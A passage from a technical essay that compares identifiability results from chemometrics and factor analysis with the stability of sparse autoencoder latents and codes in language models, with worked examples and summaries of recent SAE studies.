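The theorem applies directly to compound 1, because the other three spectra are linearly independent on channels 1 to 3. Compound 2 has only two zeros, and three spectra cannot be independent on two channels. But once we know spectrum 1, we can tell that samples 2, 3 and 4 don't contain compound 1, since each has a zero where compound 1 absorbs. Only three compounds remain in those samples, so two zeros are enough to fix spectrum 2. Spectra 3 and 4 follow in the same way.

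This step can fail if too few samples lack the known compound. Gillis and Rajkó therefore wrote a program that tries different orders. On a simulated chromatography data set with five compounds, it certified that the concentration profiles of two compounds and the spectrum of a third are unique. The other seven profiles may still be unique, because the program checks only sufficient conditions.

They also applied the theorem to word counts from 9,394 documents, where it certified every decomposition they computed with up to 100 topics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their algorithm builds its topics from columns of the data, which guarantees the equivalent of a pure sample. Also, the certificate applies to the algorithm's approximation rather than to the original counts, which have no exact factorization with so few topics.

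Noise is a common obstacle in chemistry. According to Sawall and colleagues, background signals and distorted baselines also make it unlikely that any part of a measured data set contains the signal of just one compound.

### Compounds that overlap in time

In 1995, Rolf Manne gave conditions for identifying individual compounds in chromatography, where the compounds in a mixture leave a column at different times while a detector records spectra. *Subwindow factor analysis* (Manne, Shen and Liang, 1999) restates one of his theorems. A chemist can calculate a compound's spectrum if, for every other compound, there is a time when the first is leaving the column and the other is not. These times can differ for each of the other compounds, so the first never has to leave the column alone.

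Their method compares two time intervals that have only one compound in common. The leading singular vectors of the spectra form the columns of E for one interval and F for the other. The largest singular value of EᵀF is the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces these columns span. If it is close to 1 and the second largest is much smaller, the intervals share exactly one spectrum. For four overlapping hydrocarbons, the largest value was always above 0.99. The second largest was 0.39 for one of the two compounds in the middle and 0.20 for the other.

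This calculation doesn't require nonnegative spectra, so it would also work for signed directions. But it requires linearly independent spectra, and the chemist must know when each compound is present. Even a modest sample of text would probably activate enough SAE latents to span the whole activation space. Two such samples would then share every direction, so the method could not single one out.

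Manne's theorem doesn't apply if one compound is present the whole time that another is, because the timing alone then cannot determine the spectrum of the embedded compound. This agrees with the theorem about nested supports. In the example of animals and dogs, only the "dog" direction and the activation of the "animal" latent varied with ε. Nested features can therefore be partially unique, with the direction of the more specific feature left ambiguous.

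### How often a latent reappears

If two dictionaries share 75% of their latents, every latent might have a 75% chance of recurring, or three-quarters might always recur and the rest never. These cases look the same when only two training runs are compared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with different random starts on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and all were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

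The reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near that average. About half recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% recurred in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable. The matching method allows several latents to share a partner, but strict one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same matches.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more often to the spelling of words. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "wr," and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer." The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88% of the time from the explanations alone.

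Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents from each group to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. A researcher who ignores unstable latents would therefore lose little of what the SAE contributes to typical predictions. These results are averages, so an unstable latent could still matter a lot on the few inputs that activate it.

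The share of unstable latents was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% in layer 10, and at most 4% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B with the same dictionary size. Longer training reduced the share at first, but it leveled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many latents still received explanations that scored well. Reappearance rates can therefore reveal a failure that scores for automatic explanations can miss.

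### Shared subspaces without shared axes

An unstable latent could be an accident of one training run, or it could be one of many possible axes in a subspace that every run finds. The second case would be the rotation problem of factor analysis, restricted to part of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such a subspace using the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j,

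where the σ_k are the singular values of a set of directions. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. For sets of equal size, it was 0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 0.80 for stable ones. Unstable latents are thus more concentrated, but they still occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions.

They then took the r most important directions among the unstable latents of one run, projected the unstable latents of another run onto them, and measured how much of the squared length was retained. These directions retained about as much as the second run's own r directions did. The comparison is most informative for small r, since even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would retain 59% of the squared length on average.

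Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier on one run to recognize unstable latents from their directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. For latents that never recurred, it reached an F1 score of about 0.73, while labeling every latent as unstable would score below 0.2. So unstable latents lie in a recognizable part of the activation space that is similar in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. They trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on sums of eight features. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25. The latents for the plane still spanned similar subspaces in different runs.

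Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain this low rate. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, and with four evenly spaced directions in a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them. If every run had learned at least four such latents, all the latents in the plane would have had a match. So either many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane, or the runs learned only a few directions within it. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, by contrast, rotation alone could easily prevent matches.

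The features in the plane were also partly recoverable. On inputs with exactly one unstable latent active, Gerasimov and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the stable latents and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centers were much closer to the true features than the original latents were. Chemists do the same when they remove the signal of a resolved compound to expose the next one. The procedure relied on knowing how many features the plane contained, which researchers don't know for a language model.

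In language models, a concept with several dimensions could have an identifiable subspace without identifiable axes, just as an SAE can tile a circle at any angle. Bhalla and colleagues proved a condition for finding the right subspace. Suppose a concept lies in a k-dimensional subspace and k of an SAE's directions span exactly that subspace. If every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, an ideal sparse code with low error represents the whole concept with these k directions. The limit is 1/3 for two dimensions and 1/5 for three. The theorem doesn't determine the axes, since any k directions in the subspace that meet the limit would work.

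The latents in the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B did not form such compact groups. Each concept needed many more latents than it has dimensions, and these latents partly duplicated one another. For days of the week, colors and temperatures, comparing decoder directions failed to identify which latents belonged together, while measuring which latents were active together worked well.

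If GPT-2 represents spelling as a single concept with many dimensions, this could explain why so many unstable latents respond to fragments of words. Neither paper tested this.

### Dictionaries pooled across runs

Reappearance rates can also help build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, skipping any direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that had the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly on about two million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on two standard benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. An SAE initialized with the directions that had the lowest rates reconstructed activations worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same brief training.

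During this training, some of the selected latents moved toward directions that recur less often. This suggests unstable directions help with reconstruction even though no single one is necessary. Pooling cannot remove errors that occur in every run, which may include feature absorption.

### A test of whether zeros explain stability

Researchers can judge SAE latents one by one, as chemists judge components, by publishing a reappearance rate for each latent. The chemists' theorem about zeros does not apply directly to SAEs because it requires an exact fit, no more components than dimensions, and profiles without negative entries. If directions can have negative entries, their contributions to a channel can cancel, so a zero in the data does not show that a component is absent.

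The argument about nested supports needs only nonnegative codes, so it offers a testable prediction. For each latent i, let

e_i = max_j P(latent j is active | latent i is active),

where j runs over all the other latents. If e_i is 1, some latent accompanies latent i on every input, and the direction of latent i can shift without changing the reconstruction. Latents with a high e_i should therefore reappear less often. No one appears to have tested whether patterns of zeros explain which latents are stable.

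A simple correlation could be misleading, because a latent that is active on few inputs can have a high e_i by chance and may be unstable just because it had few training examples. The comparison should be between latents that are active equally often. Feature absorption is harder to correct for, because it removes the overlap between nested features from the codes. The test should therefore begin with synthetic data, where e_i can be calculated from the true features.

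An experiment on a language model could then change the zeros directly. Suppose latent j is active on 90% of the inputs that activate latent i. One group of SAEs would train without the other 10%, so that latent i never occurs without latent j. A control group would train without an equal number of randomly chosen inputs that activate latent i. If zeros matter for stability, the direction of latent i should reappear less often in the first group than in the control. The SAEs in the first group would still agree with each other, but on a new direction, if the sparsity penalty always resolves the ambiguity in the same way, so the experiment should also compare their directions with the original.

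## Known factors with undetermined scores

A psychologist who knows every loading exactly still cannot calculate how much of a factor each person has, a problem called factor indeterminacy. It remains after someone has chosen a rotation, and testing more people doesn't reduce it. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't fully determine its codes, because two training runs can learn the same directions and still activate different latents on the same input.

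### More unknowns than tests

In the simplest factor model, the scores on three tests depend on one common factor f and a unique factor u for each test:

x₁ = l₁f + u₁

x₂ = l₂f + u₂

x₃ = l₃f + u₃.

The unique factor u₁ contains whatever affects only the first test, such as a special skill or a lucky guess. Even if we know the loadings l, we have three equations and four unknowns for each person. A fourth test adds one equation and one more unknown, its unique factor. The earlier example with vocabulary, reading, algebra and geometry has four equations and six unknowns.

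Requiring uncorrelated factors and a variance of one for f doesn't determine the scores either, as Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, shows by constructing alternatives. Let f̂ be the best linear prediction of f from the tests, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that it predicts. Take any variable s that has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the tests, such as a random number drawn for each person. Then define

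f′ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s

f″ = f̂ − √(1 − ρ²) s.

Both f′ and f″ have unit variance and correlate with every test as the true factor f does. If f′ replaces f, the unique factors change to make up the difference, and they are still uncorrelated with the common factor and with one another. The model therefore fits equally well with f, f′ or f″.

Suppose ρ² is 0.5, the tests predict that a person is 0.5 standard deviations above average, and the person's random number is 1. The person then scores 1.21 on f′, which is above average, and −0.21 on f″, which is below average.

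### Guttman's bound

Louis Guttman worked out in 1955 how much two valid sets of scores can disagree. The predicted part has variance ρ² and the random part has variance 1 − ρ², so the correlation between f′ and f″ is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

This is the lowest correlation that two valid sets of scores can have. It is 0.6 when ρ² is 0.8 and zero when ρ² is 0.5, so in the second case two psychologists with the same data and the same loadings could assign uncorrelated scores. When ρ² is below 0.5, the correlation can be negative.

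For one factor and p tests with equal loadings l,

ρ² = pl² / (1 + (p − 1)l²).

With loadings of 0.5, this gives:

| Number of tests | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Higher loadings also make factor scores better determined. The verbal factor in the earlier example has only two tests, but their loadings are 0.8, so ρ² is 0.78 and the lowest correlation is 0.56.

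*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) recommends that scores share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and preferably 80% or 90%. At the 50% minimum, Guttman's bound allows two valid sets of scores to be uncorrelated. Other researchers set thresholds for ρ, the correlation between the scores and the factor, which is numerically higher than the shared variance, ρ². *Hartmann’s Boundaries Questionnaire* applies a common rule that ρ should be at least 0.9 for scoring individuals and 0.8 for research. At these thresholds, the lowest possible correlations between two valid sets of scores are 0.62 and 0.28.

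Published factors don't always reach them. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* reports a ρ of 0.83 to 0.89 for a general factor behind many mental disorders, and 0.65 to 0.80 for the specific factors that remain once the model includes the general one. The paper describes all of these as acceptable. The lowest possible correlation between two valid sets of scores is 0.38 to 0.58 for the general factor. For the least determined specific factor it is −0.16, so a person with a high score in one valid set could well have a low score in another.

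A model can fit well even when its factor scores are indeterminate. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* notes that indeterminacy doesn't directly affect the estimates of the model's parameters.

### The dispute among psychologists

Charles Spearman introduced a general factor of intelligence, g, in 1904 and defended it in a 1927 book. E. B. Wilson pointed out in a review of the book that many different variables could serve as g. H. T. H. Piaggio then split g into a part that the tests determine and a part that they don't, and showed that the undetermined part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity.

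According to *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (Steiger, 1979), psychologists forgot this discussion while developing models with several factors. Peter Schönemann and Ming-Mei Wang revived it in the 1970s, and many of the old arguments returned.

Defenders of factor analysis often repeated Piaggio's point that adding tests makes factor scores more determinate. Peeters proves a general version for a limited number of factors that each influence a fixed share of the tests. If every test has some unique variance, the scores become fully determined only in the limit of infinitely many tests. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), objects that this reply is circular because it assumes that tests not yet written would all measure the same factors. An analyst has only the tests at hand, and Steiger writes that indeterminacy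 never disappears in practice.

Both sides are partly right, because the table shows that adding good tests greatly reduces the problem, but a psychologist with 12 tests cannot claim the accuracy that 297 would give. A few tests can sometimes determine a factor, and *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* (Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill, 1998) gives the exact conditions under which a finite number is enough. The simplest case is a test that depends on a single factor and has no unique part, so its score gives the factor directly.

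In the 1980s David Bartholomew gave a different reply. He argued that a factor score is a random quantity, so the tests give us a probability distribution for it, and researchers should report that distribution. Romeijn and Williamson accept this argument for models that include a prior distribution for the factors and have enough tests of a suitable kind. Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty but denies that this removes the problem. When ρ² is 0.5, a person's factor score still has a standard deviation of 0.71 after we know their test results. The predicted scores also have a variance of ρ², although the model assumes that the factors have a variance of one. Psychologists were still arguing about this in 1996, in a journal issue devoted to the subject.

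Another option is to replace factors with components, which are weighted sums of the test scores. Everyone who uses the same weights gets the same component scores. But as Steiger explains, the parts of the tests that the components don't capture are correlated with one another, so components don't fully account for the correlations between tests.

Like a component score, the activation of an SAE latent is uniquely determined, because the encoder computes it from the activation vector. Indeterminacy returns when a researcher interprets the latent's activation as the amount of a feature in the network.

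### When a sparse code is unique

The factor model has an overcomplete dictionary. With three tests and one common factor, the loadings form one direction and the unique factors add three more, making four directions in three dimensions. Knowing all four directions doesn't determine the factor scores. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) likewise distinguishes recovering a sparse code when the dictionary is known from recovering the dictionary itself.

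Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. Consider again the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, which lie in one plane. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Any two of these directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. If two codes with at most k active latents gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Codes with k active latents are therefore unique if

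2k < spark.

This holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which is why the vector (2, 1) had two codes in the earlier example.

Even in higher dimensions, a few directions can make the condition fail. Randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, so codes with up to 384 active latents would be unique. But three directions in one plane reduce the spark of the whole dictionary to 3, and an SAE that tiles a circle with eight latents has eight directions in one plane.

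The spark also ignores directions that are *almost* dependent. If three directions lie very close to a plane, a tiny reconstruction error is enough to make two codes equally good. Mutual coherence, μ, takes account of this. It is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring the sign, and codes are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the example μ is 0.71, so the limit is 1.21 and only codes with one active latent are guaranteed to be unique. Coherence is easy to calculate, but the guarantee it provides is weak. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the formula cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active latents in a dictionary of that size. Many SAE dictionaries also contain nearly opposite directions, which bring μ close to 1.

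The restricted isometry property looks at groups of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary D has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with up to a given number of nonzero entries, including negative ones. The vector that a sparse code produces must therefore be about as long as the code itself. For codes with two nonzero entries, the three directions in the plane have a δ of 0.71. For three entries δ is 1, because the code (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 but produces the zero vector.

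If the property holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, codes with k active latents are unique. It also limits the effect of errors. Two such codes that both reproduce an input with an error of at most ε can differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.71, this is 3.7 times the error. Nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary, because even 4,096 directions give more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40.

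*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) points out that low coherence and restricted isometry also have the drawback of excluding dictionaries with correlated directions. A language model might well give related concepts similar directions.

### Theorems for more features than dimensions

These conditions assume a known dictionary. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that the data can also determine the dictionary when there are more features than dimensions, even if the number of features n is unknown. Besides nonnegative codes and an exact fit, they assume that

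- each input has at most a fixed number of active features, however large n is;
- a feature is reasonably strong on average when it is active;
- the cosine similarity between any two directions approaches zero as n grows;
- no feature accompanies another on more than a small fraction of that feature's inputs, where "small" means far below 1/√n.

Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and fits the data has nearly the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several. Chen and colleagues show that, for each direction, some weighted combination of the inputs nearly isolates it. Roughly, averaging all the inputs that contain a feature preserves its direction, while the other features mostly fade because they vary from input to input.

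The last condition limits e_i from the proposed stability test, which is the highest probability that any single other latent is active when latent i is. For 4,096 features, e_i would have to be far below 1.6%. Even if the features were independent, with 40 active at a time, each would be active on about 1% of any other feature's inputs. Correlated features, such as those for Python code and indentation, far exceed this limit, as do nested ones, such as "dog" and "animal."

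The limit seems to matter in practice, at least for the training method that Chen and colleagues propose. They trained SAEs on data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three features active on each input. The share of features recovered fell sharply as the co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 6.25%.

The theorem is about directions, but its assumptions would eventually make the codes unique as well. If the number of active features stays fixed while the coherence goes to zero, the coherence becomes low enough to satisfy the coherence formula. An SAE with 40 active latents and 4,096 directions never satisfies it.

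### Stable directions with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove in their impossibility theorem that the codes can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. They start with k perpendicular directions and add two more in the plane of the last two. Any vector in that plane is a combination of either pair, so an encoder can switch pairs without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

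This dictionary is artificial. All its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, so with k = 40 it would reconstruct most of a 768-dimensional activation vector poorly. The theorem also allows negative codes and has no L1 penalty, which could favor one of the pairs. But one crowded plane is enough to create the ambiguity, and a trained dictionary could easily contain such planes.

To find a condition that holds for trained SAEs and that researchers can measure, Nelson and colleagues relax restricted isometry. Their approximate version doesn't consider every combination of directions. It applies only to the latents that are active on at least one of two inputs, for pairs of inputs that actually occur. They estimate how badly a dictionary violates it by

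(1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where S is such a set of latents and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between their directions. This equals the sum of a direction's squared cosine similarities with the others in the set, averaged over all the directions in S. It is zero if they are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it is about 0.10.

They then proved that if two SAEs satisfy the approximate condition and reconstruct every input well enough, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, apart from order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also requires that, for every latent, there are two inputs that share that active latent and no other. This excludes a "dog" latent that is never active without the "animal" latent, since any two inputs with dogs share both.

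Nelson and colleagues later checked the main steps in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that one assumption was too weak. They had assumed only that the inputs with a given set of active latents have sufficiently varied codes, but the proof also requires enough of those inputs to share a set of active latents in the *second* SAE. A stronger assumption about the distribution of the codes repaired the proof.

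With 40 active latents and perpendicular directions, the theorem applies only if the error is below about 0.7% of the input's length. The limit is lower if the directions are not perpendicular. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model has a typical error of about 38%.

### Encoders that miss the best code

Even if a dictionary allows only one sparse code for an input, the encoder may not find it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term "amortization gap" for the loss from using the encoder's code instead of the best sparse code. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and training succeeds.

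For example, suppose the features are the three directions in the plane and only one is active at a time, so that every code is unique. The third latent of a standard ReLU encoder must stay off for all positive multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This requires that neither its bias nor either entry of its encoder vector be positive. But then the latent also stays off for (1, 1), the direction it should detect. A TopK encoder with k = 1 avoids this failure because it keeps only the latent with the largest inner product, which for (1, 1) is the third.

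Competition alone is not always enough. Nelson and colleagues therefore tested an encoder with five steps, in which each step feeds the current code back through a learned matrix, so active latents can strengthen or suppress others. They compared four types of SAE:

- TopK, the standard version;
- AbsTopK, which keeps the k largest activations regardless of sign, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite;
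- iSAE, which adds a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition;
- iSAE-ME, which also has the five-step encoder.

All the autoencoders had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, and 768-dimensional inputs. Nelson and colleagues trained each type with different seeds and matched the latents by their directions. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one. For the last column, they replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which searches for a good code for each input separately.

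| Data | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Code overlap with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
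| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the synthetic data, weak encoders clearly limited the overlap between codes. Two AbsTopK runs learned nearly the same dictionary, but their codes had an overlap of only 0.487. Searching for the codes raised the overlap to 0.914 without changing the dictionaries, and the five-step encoder reached 0.997. The five-step encoder's error was about 3% of the input's length, several times the theorem's limit, so near-identifiability can extend well beyond the proven range.

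However, the data were favorable. Their true codes contained positive and negative values, which AbsTopK, unlike TopK, can represent with one latent per direction. The first large improvement therefore comes partly from matching the model to the data. The true directions were also random and therefore well separated. In a second data set with clustered directions, the overlap of iSAE-ME was 0.873.

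### Why real activations behave differently

On Pythia-160M, two TopK runs shared roughly 23 of the 40 latents active on an input. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap, about 22 latents. It also had the best reconstruction and the lowest overlap on the vision model DINOv2.

Nelson and colleagues mainly blame optimization. A more flexible encoder can reach a low error in more ways, and different training runs may settle on different ones. They also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few.

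The theorem applies only when the reconstruction error is tiny. A squared error of 0.148 is still far too large, so the theorem doesn't predict that the small improvement from 0.166 will make codes more stable. It is also unclear whether the activations have an exact code with 40 active latents. If the network represents some concepts as curves, or if different inputs need different numbers of latents, there may be no single correct code for the runs to recover.

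AbsTopK reduced the error by 29% on the synthetic data but increased it slightly on Pythia-160M, possibly because most real features have no meaningful opposite. Chen and colleagues assume nonnegative amounts for this reason.

Features in the language model also seem more crowded. Non-perpendicularity measured about 0.18 for TopK on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.10 on the random synthetic data. The isometry penalty reduced the Pythia figure to 0.11. This raised the overlap of the codes found by search from 0.398 to 0.472, as the theory would suggest, but the overlap of the encoder's own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2 the penalty improved both overlaps.

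For all four types on Pythia-160M, codes from the encoders agreed more than codes from matching pursuit, which was supposed to show what a better encoder could achieve. If several codes fit about equally well, a small difference between two dictionaries can lead matching pursuit to choose different ones. Two encoders with the same design may choose in the same way, which would make their codes more stable without making them more accurate. A shared starting point has a similar effect on dictionaries.

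### Stability and usefulness

Nelson and colleagues also ran part of SAEBench, a set of tests for language-model SAEs, on the Pythia-160M versions:

| SAE | Code overlap | Language-model loss (lower is better) | Sparse probing | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.398 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| AbsTopK | 0.631 | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
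| iSAE | 0.526 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.375 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The language-model loss measures how well Pythia predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept. The last two tests measure whether setting latents to zero removes one concept without affecting others.

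AbsTopK had the most stable codes but the worst score on three of the four tests. The least stable version, iSAE-ME, had the best language-model loss and, by a very small margin, the best score for targeted perturbation, but the worst score for removing spurious correlations. The sparse probing scores were practically the same. These results therefore provide no evidence that more stable codes are more useful.

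They are weak evidence against it, though. Chanin found problems with tests that set latents to zero, and Nelson and colleagues point out that such tests may also favor TopK, because zero means that a feature is absent in a TopK code but is the midpoint between two opposites in an AbsTopK code. Stability may also matter more to an auditor who reads the code for one input than to a benchmark that averages over many.

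### A range for each activation

An auditor could calculate how much a latent's activation can vary, much as Guttman did for factor scores. With the dictionary and the reconstruction fixed, the auditor would find the latent's lowest and highest activation among all nonnegative codes whose sum is at most, say, 10% above the minimum. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

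For the vector (2, 1) and the three directions in the plane, the first latent's activation can be anywhere from 1 to 2 without a limit on the sum. The 10% limit narrows this range to 1 to 1.41. A latent whose range starts at zero need not be active. This method is a proposal. It limits the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents, so its ranges may include codes that a TopK SAE could not produce.

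## Repeated measurements under changed conditions

Chemists often have information about a mixture beyond its spectra. They may know how a reaction proceeds, have a pure sample of one compound, or be able to measure the same compounds again in different amounts. This information rules out some of the matrices T that nonnegativity allows, and a second measurement can rule out all but those that only change order and scale.

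### A kinetic model

In the two-channel example, the mixtures had channel 1 values between 0.32 and 0.68, which left wide ranges for the pure spectra, p and q. Suppose the chemist also knows that compound 1 turns into compound 2 at a rate proportional to the amount of compound 1 left. The channel 1 value at time t is then

m(t) = q + (p − q)e^(−kt).

Three measurements, ten minutes apart, give 0.68, 0.44 and 0.32. The value falls by 0.24 and then by 0.12, so each fall is half the one before. The remaining falls add up to 0.06 + 0.03 + … = 0.12, so the value approaches 0.20, the true q. If the reaction started from pure compound 1 about 3.2 minutes before the first measurement, extending the curve back to that time gives 0.80, the true p, so the chemist finds both values without measuring either pure compound.

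A kinetic model can also leave two separate answers. When one compound turns into a second and the second into a third, swapping the two rates gives an equally good fit. If the second step is really twice as fast as the first, the swapped model makes the middle compound's spectrum the average of the first two compounds' true spectra. This average is nonnegative, so the chemist needs other evidence to reject it.

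### A known spectrum

In *How to apply the complementarity and coupling theorems in MCR methods*, Sawall, Kubis and colleagues explain how knowing one factor restricts the other. By the complementarity theorem, if a chemist knows the spectra of s₀ out of s compounds, the concentration profiles of the other compounds lie in a space of s − s₀ dimensions. If only one spectrum is missing, this space is a line, so that compound's concentration profile is unique apart from scale.

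In the two-channel example, suppose the chemist knows that compound 1 has the spectrum (0.8, 0.2). The vector (−1, 4) is perpendicular to this spectrum, so taking the inner product of a mixture with (−1, 4) removes compound 1. The result is the amount of compound 2 multiplied by 4 − 5q, an unknown constant that is the same for every mixture.

The spectrum of compound 2 is still ambiguous, since q can be anywhere from 0 to 0.32. For a mixture that is half compound 1, valid estimates of that share now range from 37.5% to 62.5%, instead of 26% to 74%. Knowing where a compound is absent can narrow the range much further. Tauler recommends setting a small upper limit there instead of an exact zero, because chemists usually know only that the amount is negligible.

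The theorem doesn't apply to an overcomplete dictionary. If the known directions span the activation space, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so we couldn't isolate the last latent this way even if we knew 4,095 of the 4,096 directions.

### The same compounds in two samples

In 1944 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed resolving the rotation of factors by comparing two data sets in which the same factors have different relative strengths. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the Parafac Procedure*, extended this idea to a method called parallel factor analysis, or PARAFAC. Its data form a three-way array, such as spectra recorded at the same times in several samples. Each entry is

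x_ijk = Σ_r a_ir s_rj p_kr,

where a_ir is the relative amount of component r at time i, s_rj is its value on channel j, and p_kr is its strength in sample k.

With two samples we can write this as

X₁ = AP₁S, X₂ = AP₂S,

where P₁ and P₂ are diagonal matrices of strengths. If all the matrices are invertible, S cancels:

X₂X₁⁻¹ = A(P₂P₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of X₂X₁⁻¹, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of one component's strengths in the two samples. If the ratios all differ, the eigenvectors are unique apart from order and scale, and so is A. We can then compute S from X₁. The calculation doesn't assume nonnegativity, so it also works for directions with negative entries. For larger tables, we first use the singular value decomposition to reduce the problem to square matrices.

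For example, take the same two compounds and let their relative amounts at two times be (2, 1) and (1, 1). The second sample contains three times as much of compound 1 and twice as much of compound 2:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, time 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Sample 1, time 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sample 2, time 1 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Sample 2, time 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Nonnegativity alone allows p to be anywhere from 0.65 to 1 and q anywhere from 0 to 0.5. But X₂X₁⁻¹ has rows (4, −2) and (1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 3 and 2, with eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). The eigenvectors are the true time profiles, and they give the true spectra, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

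If both compounds were three times as strong in the second sample, X₂ would equal 3X₁. Every vector would then be an eigenvector, and the second sample would not help separate the compounds. Noise also causes larger errors in the eigenvectors as the two compounds' ratios approach each other.

Harshman (1972), in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, proved that two samples are enough to identify any number of components uniquely if their ratios all differ and there are no more components than rows or columns. If two components share a ratio, only those two remain ambiguous. Harshman had earlier studied uniqueness much as SAE researchers do now, by fitting the same data from different starting points and checking whether the solutions agreed.

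Chemists use the two-sample calculation to measure concentrations. In Faber, Lorber and Kowalski's *Generalized Rank Annihilation Method*, one sample is for calibration and the other is unknown, and the eigenvalues give the ratio of each chemical's concentrations in the two samples.

### Kruskal's condition

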